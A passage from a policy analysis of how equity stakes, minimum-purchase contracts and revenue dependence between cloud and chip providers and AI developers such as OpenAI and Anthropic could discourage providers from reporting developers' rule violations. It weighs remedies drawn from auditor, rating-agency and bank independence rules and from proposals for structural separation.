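Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion when the two companies restructured their partnership in October 2025, though later fundraising has probably reduced the percentage. Microsoft also took a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

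Providers have also begun to invest in each other's partners. Amazon completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, and Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. These investments could weaken a provider's incentive to protect any one developer, because a scandal at Anthropic might send customers to OpenAI, which Amazon also partly owns. They would not weaken that incentive if the scandal led to stricter rules for every developer.

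### Investment that returns as rent

When a provider invests in a customer, much of the money can return to the provider as revenue. Suppose a provider buys $10 billion of new shares in a developer, and the developer spends the $10 billion on renting the provider's chips. The provider has its cash back and reports $10 billion in revenue. If the chips cost $6 billion to supply, it has in effect paid $6 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. This isn't necessarily improper, because the developer gets real computing power that it would have had to buy from someone. But part of the provider's revenue now depends on its own willingness to invest, and the same bad news could reduce both that revenue and the value of the shares.

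The contracts published with Anthropic's filing also make future investment conditional. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue, and that Amazon's funding depends on how much chip capacity Anthropic takes. The targets are blacked out. Under terms like these, a developer that lost its chips for three months might miss a target and lose an investment too, so it would have even more reason to ask its provider to stay quiet.

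Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, has the most direct arrangement. It leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept notes, which are promises to pay later, for up to $42 billion of the rent. Anthropic can never draw the money in cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion over five years. Broadcom gets its money back only if Anthropic does well.

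### Minimum purchases and exclusive contracts

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $276.2 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Microsoft's contract, for at least $44.9 billion by June 2033, also lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

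When a developer has a minimum-purchase contract, the provider's incentive to report it depends on what the developer would owe if a regulator suspended it. If the developer still owed the minimum, the provider would lose little income by reporting it, at least while the developer could pay. If the suspension released the developer from the contract, the provider could lose ten years of income. A provider that cut off a customer on mere suspicion would also risk the customer calling that a breach and trying to leave. A law that relied on providers to enforce rules would need to settle both points, since companies keep most of these terms confidential.

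Exclusive contracts used to be common but have mostly ended. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider until January 2025, and then had the right to make the first offer on new capacity until October of that year. In July 2026 it also gave up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*). Exclusivity was bad for independence, but a sole provider could see nearly all of the developer's computing.

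### Dependence on one customer

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, more than either Xbox or search and advertising did, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was about 11% of the $92.3 billion total in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. In the year to June, OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion, and it owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of that month, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). The unpaid bills equalled about three months of revenue from OpenAI at that year's average rate.

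Microsoft could survive losing 11% of its revenue, but *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) estimates that OpenAI supplies around 70% of its AI revenue. The 70% figure is probably the better guide to Microsoft's behaviour, because the people who would notice a suspicious training run and decide whether to report it are likely to work in the AI business.

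At the end of 2025, Microsoft attributed about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of contracted commercial business to OpenAI. The backlog stood at $677 billion in September 2026. Amazon looks less exposed to Anthropic, whose minimum commitment is about 19% of Amazon's cloud backlog of roughly $578 billion.

Oracle depends on OpenAI as a customer but has no large known stake in it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years. Two months later, Oracle's entire backlog was $523 billion. Early in 2026, Oracle announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion within the year, partly by borrowing, to build the data centres. A rule against owning shares in customers would not affect Oracle, although Oracle may have more to lose if OpenAI were suspended than Amazon would if Anthropic were.

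Developers depend on the providers for sales as well as chips. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the providers' online marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. The providers bill the customers, take a fee and pass on the rest to the developer. A provider could therefore punish a developer that complains about it by restricting the developer's sales as well as its access to chips. A provider that reports a developer could also lose these fees on top of what the developer pays for chips.

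### A chipmaker's stake in its buyers

Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave, owns part of it and has agreed to buy computing capacity from it. Nvidia held about 6% of CoreWeave before the company went public in March 2025 and bought another $2 billion of shares in January 2026. A September 2025 agreement, initially worth $6.3 billion, requires Nvidia to pay until April 2032 for any capacity that CoreWeave cannot rent to others. This guarantee helps CoreWeave borrow money, much of which it spends on Nvidia chips.

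CoreWeave needs the support because it has so few customers. Microsoft alone accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and the two largest customers together accounted for 77%. OpenAI later signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion and received $350 million in CoreWeave shares, which made it a part-owner of its provider.

Nvidia's financial ties to a provider matter for enforcement, because Heim and colleagues suggested refusing new chips to providers that break the rules. A government that relied on Nvidia to withhold the chips would be asking Nvidia to damage a company that Nvidia partly owns and whose idle machines it must pay for. Nvidia would lose less in a shortage, when it could sell the same chips to someone else.

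### Providers that build rival models

Google has competed with Anthropic from the beginning. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft was mainly OpenAI's partner until 2026, when it introduced its own advanced models under revised terms that let it compete directly. SpaceX, xAI's owner, has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029.

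In a filing, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first and could "gain insight" into its business that helps them compete, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Companies list risks broadly in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that any provider has done either. It does show that a very large customer, with better access to the contracts than any outsider, thinks the risk is real enough to disclose.

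Even without any special right to information, a provider knows how many chips a customer has ordered for next year, when a long training run starts and how fast use of the finished model grows.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The fullest official study of these ties is by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships, using a power to study an industry without alleging that anyone has broken the law. The orders covered the partnership agreements, the reasons for them, their effect on decisions such as product releases, the companies' oversight rights, and their own analyses of competition.

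The FTC's staff published a report in January 2025 on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The providers had invested more than $20 billion in total. In return they received equity or a share of the developers' revenue, along with some rights to consultation, control or exclusive access. The agreements required the developers to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. The partners also exchanged confidential technical and financial information.

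Based on this, the staff raised three concerns about competition. The partnerships could leave other developers short of chips and engineers, make it costly for the partner to switch providers, and give the provider sensitive information that its rivals lack. The report did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law, and two of the five commissioners dissented from part of it.

The report is strong evidence that the ties exist and of how they work, because the staff could demand contracts that nobody outside the companies had seen. It provides no evidence that providers conceal their customers' violations, because the staff did not look for this. Its investment figures are also out of date, since Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI is more than twice the total for all three partnerships in the report.

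No case against the three partnerships appears to have followed, though the FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, which press accounts say includes its cloud and AI businesses. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority examined all three partnerships and decided none qualified for a full merger investigation. It found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control, that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, and that Amazon's deal was below the legal thresholds.

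Merger law tests whether one company can influence or control another. A company with a large non-voting stake in another can easily pass that test and still be a poor choice to check the other company's claims, because it could lose too much by telling the truth.

### When concealment pays

A simple calculation shows how much a stake can affect a provider's decision to report a violation. Let *L* be what the provider loses by reporting it, *p* the chance that someone else discovers it if the provider stays silent, and *F* the penalty for concealing it. A provider that cares only about money will conceal the violation when *L* is greater than *p* × *F*.

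In a hypothetical case, reporting would cost the provider $3 billion in lost profit and reduce the value of its stake by $10 billion, and the chance of discovery is 10%.

- With the stake, *L* is $13 billion, so the penalty must exceed $130 billion to make honesty pay.
- Without the stake, *L* is $3 billion, and the penalty must exceed $30 billion.

A $10 billion loss is realistic, since Amazon would lose that much if Anthropic's value fell by less than 5%. A $130 billion penalty is far outside the range of real fines. It would equal almost eleven months of Microsoft's profit at the rate of its latest quarter. The European Commission's 2018 fine on Google over Android, one of the largest ever for a technology company, was €4.3 billion.

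The formula slightly exaggerates the problem because it treats the penalty as the only loss for a provider that gets caught. The violation would then be public, so the provider would also lose the profit and the value of the stake. Concealment is therefore profitable only when *L* is greater than *p* × (*L* + *F*). With the same figures, the necessary penalty falls from $130 billion to $117 billion, or from $30 billion to $27 billion without the stake. The correction is proportionally larger when detection is more likely. At a 50% chance of discovery, the necessary penalty for the provider with the stake would be $13 billion, against $26 billion under the simpler formula.

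Better detection therefore helps more than bigger fines, because fines soon reach the limit of what a court would impose or a company could pay. Selling the stake also helps a great deal, but even then the penalty in the example is several times larger than any likely fine.

The formula could understate the problem for two reasons. First, the provider may never have to decide whether to conceal anything, because it can choose not to analyse its usage records. It can then plead ignorance, and regulators usually punish carelessness less than lying. Second, losing the developer's business may matter more to the manager who handles the account than to the company, if the manager's bonus depends on the account and someone else would be held responsible for the fine.

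### What keeps providers honest

Developers now spread their work across providers, which reduces the rent any one provider can lose. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, a total also reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The three big clouds' minimums are only about 31% of that total. Anthropic has written software that assigns its work to different makes of chip at different providers. It has also begun to lease data centres that outside partners will run for it, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Besides its contracts with Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon in November 2025.

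Concealing a violation may also be riskier when a developer uses several providers. Suppose two other providers can see signs of the same violation, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it, independently of the other. The chance that at least one reports it is 51%, and under the simple formula the penalty needed in the example drops from $130 billion to about $25 billion. This works only if each provider sees enough to recognise the violation, which it may not if the developer has split its training among them. Diversification also doesn't remove providers' financial stakes in developers. Amazon would lose on its Anthropic shares even if the forbidden training run had taken place on Google's chips.

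Concealing a problem also exposes a provider to legal penalties and damage to its reputation. In the United States, knowingly lying to the federal government is a crime that can carry a five-year prison sentence, which should worry the executive who signs a report more than a fine on the company would. Shareholders might also sue a listed provider that hid a serious problem at a major customer. Concealment usually requires several engineers to stay silent, and any of them could go to a regulator or a newspaper.

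Reputation has failed as a safeguard before. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. Protecting Enron made no sense for the firm as a whole, which collapsed within a year of Enron's bankruptcy, but Enron was an enormous client for the Houston office that did the audit. The same difficulty arises with Microsoft's 11% and 70%.

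No compute provider is publicly known to have made a false report to protect an AI developer. This is weak comfort, because governments have so far required few such reports, and a successful concealment would not be known. Evidence from other industries is less reassuring. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59%. The researchers then assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

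## Limits on ownership, revenue dependence and shared control

In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors. AI developers will continue to choose and pay their compute providers, so rules for providers must either reduce the financial tie or shield the staff who check customers from it. Heim and colleagues suggested using antitrust law, among other means, to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentives for collusion, but they proposed no figures. Banks, auditors and credit rating agencies already work under numerical limits, and lawmakers could adapt some of these for compute providers.

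### Disclosure and arm's-length terms

The mildest rule would make providers publish how much they earn from companies they invest in. Lee (2026), in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, proposes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) require cloud companies to report the share of their cloud revenue that comes from firms in which they hold shares, debt or instruments convertible into shares. Lee believes the SEC could do this without new legislation.

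Lee's main concern is how much of the demand for computing the providers have funded themselves. That figure would not capture a provider's dependence on customers it hasn't funded. Oracle has no large known stake in OpenAI, so it could report almost nothing even though OpenAI may account for more than half of its backlog. A list of each provider's largest customers would show this dependence. The SEC (2021) already requires such a list from credit rating agencies, the firms that judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Each agency files an annual list of its 20 largest issuers and subscribers, with the revenue from each across all services.

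American banks must also deal at arm's length with their affiliates, which are mostly companies under the same control as the bank. Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on transactions with affiliates*, a bank may provide services to an affiliate only on terms at least as favourable to the bank as those it gives unrelated companies. If no comparable deal exists, the terms must be ones it would in good faith offer an outsider. A compute provider under this rule could not give a developer it partly owned cheaper chips or easier credit than it would offer other customers. Proving a breach would be difficult, because there are few comparable deals for a developer that buys $110 billion of capacity over a decade.

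Fair prices would not make the provider a better checker, though. Amazon could charge Anthropic the full market rate and still lose billions on its Anthropic shares by reporting a violation. It might even have slightly more to lose, since it would be earning more rent.

### Barriers inside the provider

A provider would need a barrier between its sales staff and the people who examine usage records, so that the sales staff could not ask for leniency. A provider that trains its own models would also need to keep those records from its AI laboratory.

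Such barriers can fail. S&P Global Ratings had separate employees for managing clients and for setting ratings. According to the SEC (2022), the commercial employees still tried several times over five days in August 2017 to pressure the analysts over the rating of a mortgage-backed security. The SEC brought charges more than five years later. At Egan-Jones, a much smaller agency, the SEC found that in 2019 Egan, then head of the ratings group, took part in marketing to a client while helping to decide its rating. A small specialist cloud could easily have the same problem, because the same few people may sell the capacity, run the machines and read the logs.

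Both cases also support having a rule, because the SEC could punish the pressure itself without proving that any rating was wrong. The same power would help a supervisor of compute providers, which could find it very difficult to prove that a provider misjudged a training run.

An independent compliance officer could monitor the barriers. Rating agencies must send the SEC an annual report on their compliance, and the chief executive must sign a statement on whether internal controls worked. At a compute provider, the officer's pay should not depend on sales, and the officer should be free to take concerns directly to the supervisor.

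Such an officer would be helped by a rule like the one in European Union audit law, under which an auditor who reports suspected irregularities to the authorities in good faith does not breach any duty of confidentiality. The rest of the procedure would be a poor model. The auditor must first tell the client and invite it to investigate, and a developer given that warning could move a training run elsewhere.

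### Board seats and exclusive contracts

The SEC (2021) does not accept an auditor as independent if one of its partners or professional employees sits on the client's board. Members of an audit team must also generally wait at least a year before taking charge of the client's financial reporting. Both rules would be easy to apply to compute providers, and they would impose little burden today because Microsoft has already given up its observer seat at OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have almost no votes in Anthropic.

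A ban on exclusive contracts could do more, because developers would be freer to spread their work among providers. But exclusivity has mostly ended, and a large minimum purchase can have a similar effect. A developer that owes Amazon $110 billion whether or not it uses the chips has little reason to take that work elsewhere. To have much effect, the ban would also have to limit minimum purchases, but lenders rely on those.

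### How much of a customer a provider may own

Auditor independence rules bar an audit firm and the staff on the audit from holding any shares, bonds or options in the client. They also forbid loans in either direction, apart from a few ordinary consumer loans such as mortgages, and bar the client from investing in the auditor. Under these rules, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could not check the AI developers they have invested in, and CoreWeave could not check OpenAI, which owns shares in CoreWeave.

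Bank law is more permissive. The Federal Reserve's *Transactions Between Member Banks and Their Affiliates (Regulation W)* treats a company as controlling another if it holds at least 25% of any class of voting shares, and presumes control if it holds at least 25% of the equity, even without voting rights. Options and convertible securities normally count as if the holder had already exercised or converted them. For certain investments that a bank's parent company makes in other industries, the threshold is 15% of the equity. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI in October 2025 would have exceeded the 25% threshold, while Amazon's 14.7% stake in Anthropic would fall just below the 15% threshold.

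A percentage cap on ownership is a weak limit when the developer is worth so much. If a law let a provider own at most 5% of any developer it had to check, Amazon would have to sell about $145 billion of its Anthropic shares at the offer price and would keep $75 billion. A 5% fall in Anthropic's value would then cost Amazon $3.75 billion instead of $11 billion. With a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty needed to deter Amazon from concealing a violation to avoid that loss would drop from about $99 billion to $34 billion, which is still more than any court is likely to impose.

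The cap should cover loans as well as shares. Otherwise a provider could avoid it by taking loan notes instead of shares, as Google's latest deal with Anthropic allows.

Regulation W limits a bank's total exposure to its affiliates. The bank's loans to one affiliate, together with its investments in it and guarantees for it, may not exceed 10% of the bank's capital, or 20% for all affiliates combined. The bank must also take collateral worth 100% to 130% of each loan, depending on the type of asset. Under the same rule, a compute provider that lent a developer $10 billion against chips would need $13 billion worth of them. The developer's own shares would not count as collateral, and neither would intangible assets, probably including the AI model itself, unless the Federal Reserve approved them.

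Banks must also count money they pay to a third party if it ends up with an affiliate. A similar rule for compute providers would cover funding that a provider routes to a developer through a separate data-centre company.

Regulation W's 10% and 20% limits have no special meaning for compute providers. According to a Federal Reserve staff memo (2021), Congress wanted to prevent misuse of a bank's resources and to stop the bank from passing its federal subsidy to affiliates. A cloud company has no insured deposits and so no such subsidy. The regulation's method of counting loans, guarantees and indirect payments is more useful than its limits.

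### Exposure limits and revenue limits

The Basel Committee's *Large exposures* standard is meant to ensure that a bank survives the sudden failure of any one borrower. A bank's exposure to a single borrower or group of connected borrowers may not exceed 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money. For exposures between the world's most important banks, the limit is 15%. Banks must report every exposure of 10% or more, as well as their 20 largest exposures regardless of size. A bank that breaches the limit must tell its supervisor immediately and correct the breach rapidly.

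A provider with $40 billion of capital might own $6 billion of a developer's shares, be owed $3 billion in rent and have guaranteed $2 billion of the developer's debts. Its exposure would be $11 billion, or 27.5% of capital, which is above the $10 billion limit. If the developer had also promised $100 billion of rent over the next ten years, the exposure would be the same, because the Basel standard counts what a bank could lose on existing claims and ignores future sales. The data centre that the provider built for this customer wouldn't count either, though it might stand empty if the customer failed. An exposure limit copied from banking would therefore leave out much of the provider's dependence on the developer.

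Revenue does matter under the standard when a bank decides whether to treat two borrowers as a single risk. The bank must assess this if one borrower gets at least half of its receipts from the other, as a landlord might from a major tenant. Microsoft supplied 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, so a bank with large loans to both would have had to assess whether to treat them as one. It could have kept them separate by showing that CoreWeave could replace Microsoft's business soon enough.

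Auditors and rating agencies have limits on revenue itself:

- A US rating agency may not rate a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the last financial year.
- In the EU, an auditor that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed company, bank or insurer for three years running must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. If the share stays above 15%, the committee may keep the auditor for at most two more years.
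- The international ethics code for accountants, in IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), also uses 15% for clients of public importance. After two years the auditor must consider having an outsider review its work before it signs, and after five years it must normally leave. For other clients, reviews start after five years above 30%, and the code does not force the auditor to leave.

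These rules all assume that a checker can drop a client without much damage to either side. Unlike an auditor, a compute provider owns the facilities its customers depend on. If it had to give up its largest customer after five years, the customer would lose its machines and the provider would have an empty data centre. The EU also limits an auditor's fees for other services to 70% of the audit fee, but that ratio is meaningless for a provider that charges customers for computing and not for checking.

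Suppose a provider earns 62 of its 100 units of revenue from one customer, and a rule limits any single customer to 25% of revenue. If the provider keeps all of that customer's business, its total revenue must reach 248, since 62 is a quarter of 248. Revenue from other customers must therefore grow from 38 to 186, almost fivefold. A 10% limit would require 558 units from other customers, nearly fifteen times the current amount. The provider could also meet the 25% limit by turning work away, but if other revenue stayed at 38, it could accept only 12.7 units from the large customer and would lose about half of its total revenue.

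If the provider's other revenue rises by 50% a year and the large customer's spending stays level, that customer's share of the provider's revenue falls to 25% in about four years. If the customer's spending instead rises by 20% a year, this takes about seven years.

How strict a revenue limit is depends on which revenue the law counts. OpenAI provides only about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, so Microsoft would easily meet a 25% limit on that measure. But OpenAI provides around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, and Microsoft's other AI revenue would have to grow sevenfold to bring that share down to 25%. IESBA tells audit firms to look beyond firm-wide revenue and also ask how much a client matters to one partner or office, and whether the partner's pay depends on that client. For compute providers, a limit based on AI revenue would address the real problem more directly, but it would be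 easier to manipulate because companies have some freedom in deciding what to call AI revenue.

### Time to comply

The SEC has relaxed its 10% limit for rating agencies several times. In an early case, it temporarily exempted LACE Financial Corp (SEC, *Order Granting Temporary Exemption of LACE Financial Corp*, 2008). Realpoint requested the same relief a few months later, arguing that the limit prevented a small firm from developing its business (SEC, 2008). Kroll and Morningstar obtained exemptions in December 2013 (SEC, *Exchange Act Exemptive Notices and Orders*). In March 2026, however, the SEC turned down Egan-Jones, which had received a request for an unusually large number of ratings from one client (Bloomberg Law, *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits*, 2026).

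A specialist AI cloud often starts out like Egan-Jones, needing one very large order to grow. A fixed timetable for meeting the limit would be better than case-by-case exemptions, which would leave the provider's lenders guessing what the regulator would decide. The Basel Committee's *Large exposure rules for global systemically important banks* gives a bank 12 months to meet the 15% limit after it joins the list of such banks. A compute provider would need longer, because a bank can sell loans or let them run off in that time, but a provider can't find tenants for half of its data centres.

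IESBA's approach fits computing better because outside review starts years before the auditor has to leave. The auditor can stay beyond five years if no other firm could do the work, a regulator or professional body agrees, and the reviews continue. A version for compute providers might work as follows, with illustrative figures. Any provider that gets more than 30% of its AI revenue from one developer would have an outside examiner check its reports on that developer from the start. The developer's share would have to fall below 50% after five years and below 25% after eight. Existing contracts would run to their end, but the provider could not extend them while it was over the limit.

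Looser limits on revenue dependence for young providers would favour the companies with the strongest reason to keep quiet about a customer. Looser limits make sense only if outside checks on those providers are stricter than on other providers.

### What the limits would cost

Providers rely on large long-term contracts to finance data centres, because a bank will lend billions for a building full of chips if a well-known tenant has promised to rent it for years. If no customer could account for more than 25% of revenue, a provider would need at least four tenants, and few developers rent on that scale. This is a good argument for delaying a revenue limit on new providers, but it does little to justify letting providers own shares in their customers, because Oracle won its enormous contract with OpenAI without owning any of its shares.

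A provider that owns shares in a developer has more reason to design chips for it or wait for payment, because the provider will profit if the developer succeeds. A young developer can also offer shares when it has little cash. Anthropic needs this help less now that it can sell shares to the public, but a start-up may still need it. The law could apply the ownership cap only to developers that train models large enough to require checks, and give a provider a few years to sell down its stake if a developer grows past that size.

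The objection that caps favour the hyperscalers is harder to answer. If the revenue limit were measured against company-wide revenue, Microsoft could take on a customer that CoreWeave had to refuse. The work would move from a provider that depends on its customers' rent to one that owns shares in developers and trains competing models, which could easily make the checking worse. A government that wanted revenue limits would need to measure them against AI revenue and also cap ownership. Even then, Amazon and Google would find new AI customers more easily than a specialist would.

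### Whether similar rules have worked

Finding breaches of these rules is much easier than showing that the rules make people honest. In 2018, Egan-Jones continued to rate a client that had supplied at least 10% of the firm's revenue the year before. TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) criticises the SEC for amending its auditor rules without considering whether audit firms complied with the existing ones or whether poor compliance made them less sceptical of clients.

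In a 2002 study of American companies in financial distress, the accounting researchers DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that auditors with high consulting fees from a client were no less likely to warn that it might fail. They suggested that the fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees. This is evidence against strict fee limits, but it may not apply to a compute provider that gets most of its revenue from one customer, because a large audit firm has thousands of clients.

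Regulators have also relaxed the bank limits when they became inconvenient. During the credit crisis in 2007, the Federal Reserve allowed several large banks to exceed the affiliate limits to support their securities businesses. Congress responded in 2010 by giving the federal deposit insurer the power to object to such exemptions. Even when enforced, the limits are meant to keep banks solvent, and solvency does not prevent a bank from lying.

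The Gujarat experiment is better evidence than any of this, but it did not test caps on ownership or revenue. The argument for applying such caps to compute providers therefore rests mainly on how much money is involved.

### When the provider and the developer are one company

The table shows how each rule would affect the concealment calculation, in which *L* is what the provider loses by reporting a violation and *p* is the chance that someone else discovers it. None of the rules changes *F*, the penalty for concealment.

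| Rule | Effect on a provider with outside customers | Effect when it owns the whole developer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of revenue | may raise *p* slightly, by showing a supervisor where to look | none |
| Arm's-length terms | little; may raise *L* through higher rent | little |
| Information barriers | same *L* for the company, but less pressure on the staff who decide | weak |
| Independent compliance officer | raises *p* | raises *p*, if the officer can go to the supervisor |
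| Ban on board seats | almost none | none |
| Ban on exclusive contracts | lowers *L* through rent; may raise *p* | none for work on its own chips |
| Ownership cap | lowers *L* through shares | none, unless the company must sell the developer |
| Exposure or revenue limit | lowers *L* through loans and rent | none |

Regulation W has the same gap. It treats most of a bank's subsidiaries as part of the bank, so money that moves between them does not count towards the limits. By that reasoning, Google DeepMind is part of Google, and Google could give it any number of chips without a transaction that a regulator could cap. Google could build barriers between its cloud staff and its researchers and appoint a compliance officer to monitor them, but everyone would work for the same chief executive, and the shareholders would bear the whole loss if the officer reported a violation.

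## Separating cloud businesses from AI development

Structural separation would bar a company from owning both infrastructure and the businesses that depend on it. Google, for example, would have to give up either its cloud business or its AI models. Several American scholars and at least one member of Congress want to apply this rule to cloud companies, mainly to make the AI industry more competitive.

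### From separate accounts to separate owners

The mildest form of separation requires a company to keep separate accounts for each business. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, already report their cloud revenue separately, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025). Fuller accounts could show what a cloud business charges its own AI laboratory, which would help a regulator spot favouritism. But separate accounts would not reduce what shareholders lose if the cloud business reports the laboratory for breaking a rule.

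Moving the cloud business into a separate subsidiary goes further. BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, runs its local network through Openreach, a company with its own board that must also serve BT's competitors. A similar cloud subsidiary could employ compliance staff who do not answer to anyone in AI research. But BT owns all of Openreach, and a parent that likewise owned all of its cloud subsidiary would bear the whole loss from an honest report.

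Under separate ownership, the cloud and AI businesses no longer share a parent company, but they may still share owners. If Alphabet spun off its cloud business by giving shares in it to existing shareholders, the same people would initially own both companies. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes and could control both companies unless the law made them choose one. The new cloud company might also start its own AI laboratory later. The strictest form of separation therefore also bans each company from entering the other's business.

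### Where to draw the line

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They would separate the cloud from models and applications. For now they would let one company own both chips and a cloud, because it is unclear how much the two gain from being designed together.

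Ramzanali draws the line in the same place but defines it more exactly. He puts rented infrastructure, such as processors and storage, on one side, along with the platforms on which customers build and run their own software. AI models, AI applications and finished software sold over the internet are on the other side. He sees no feasible way to split infrastructure from platforms.

AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several alternatives, which would affect different companies:

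- Keeping cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, would let Amazon keep its cloud but not its Nova models.
- Making the big technology companies divest their clouds would let Amazon keep Nova but not its cloud.
- Keeping developers of foundation models out of other AI markets could stop OpenAI from selling ChatGPT, an application built on its own models.
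- Forbidding chip designers to invest in AI developers would stop Nvidia from buying shares in OpenAI, but not in compute providers such as CoreWeave.

### The argument from market structure

Narechania and Sitaraman first note that a few companies dominate the cloud and also sell models and applications. Such a company can charge rival developers more than it charges its own laboratory, copy a customer's product, or sell its own models below cost until competitors leave. They cite a database service Amazon launched in 2019, which drew on the open-source project MongoDB and then competed with it.

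They argue that antitrust law covers little of this. In 2009 the US Supreme Court considered a complaint that AT&T charged rival internet providers a high wholesale price for its lines while selling its own retail service cheaply. The court rejected the complaint because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell wholesale to these rivals, and so no duty to leave them a profit margin. A company that complains of below-cost pricing must also show that the seller could later recover its losses. Such cases can take years, and a developer may not dare to sue the company that supplies its chips.

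Narechania and Sitaraman draw on the older law of railways, telephones and other utilities, which sets rules in advance. They favour separation partly because it is easy to enforce. A regulator only has to check whether a company owns a prohibited business, whereas enforcing neutrality rules means examining its prices and service. They also expect separation to encourage innovation, since investors avoid start-ups that a dominant platform is likely to drive out of business.

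The article's argument is weaker where it compares computing to electricity because, according to the same article, cloud companies are moving away from plain computing power towards specialised hardware and services. If a developer's software works best on one company's chips, computing isn't much like electricity, and separating cloud companies from model developers could do more damage. But a developer that cannot easily switch providers is also easier to exploit.

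Ramzanali uses much of the same reasoning in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, to call for Amazon, Microsoft and Google to divest their cloud businesses. He contrasts today's ties between clouds and AI developers with the dot-com boom of the 1990s, when telecommunications companies and internet start-ups both bet on growth but stayed in separate sectors.

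Heim and colleagues worry instead about whether a provider will tell the government the truth about a developer. Separation could serve both competition and honest oversight, but the best place to draw the line depends on which matters more. The worst case for competition is a company that rents chips to its rivals, while the worst case for oversight is a developer that trains models in its own data centres, where no outside provider can see what it does. Ramzanali exempts such private clouds because companies of all sizes run their own computers and he thinks this does not distort the market. He acknowledges that companies such as Meta could remain integrated as a result.

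### A draft law and its gaps

Ramzanali's paper includes the text of a bill. Starting twelve months after enactment, no company that offers cloud infrastructure or platforms could own, control or have a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, or that sells finished software. A cloud company could still use AI solely to improve its cloud's own operations. The separated businesses could not share directors, staff or contractors. Because the ban covers businesses that use AI, as nearly every large business now does, Amazon would have to sell its Nova models and also separate its cloud from its retail business.

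The bill also counts a cloud company's owners as cloud providers, so it would cover Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Anyone able to affect the strategic decisions of both a cloud company and an AI developer would have to give up one of them.

But the bill's definitions are too broad. They give a company a beneficial interest in another if it has access to the other's competitively sensitive information. Every cloud company has such information about its customers' plans. Read literally, the bill could treat even an independent cloud company as having an interest in every large developer it serves, and so forbid it to serve them. A provider that checked developers for the government would need even more of this information. An exception for information that a provider needs to serve or check a customer would solve the problem.

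The bill would also stop a cloud company from owning a business that offers AI models to customers, even models that other companies developed. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, offers Anthropic's models. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies' marketplaces, so a law meant to help independent developers could close one of their main sales channels. The obvious remedy is to let cloud companies resell models in which they have no stake.

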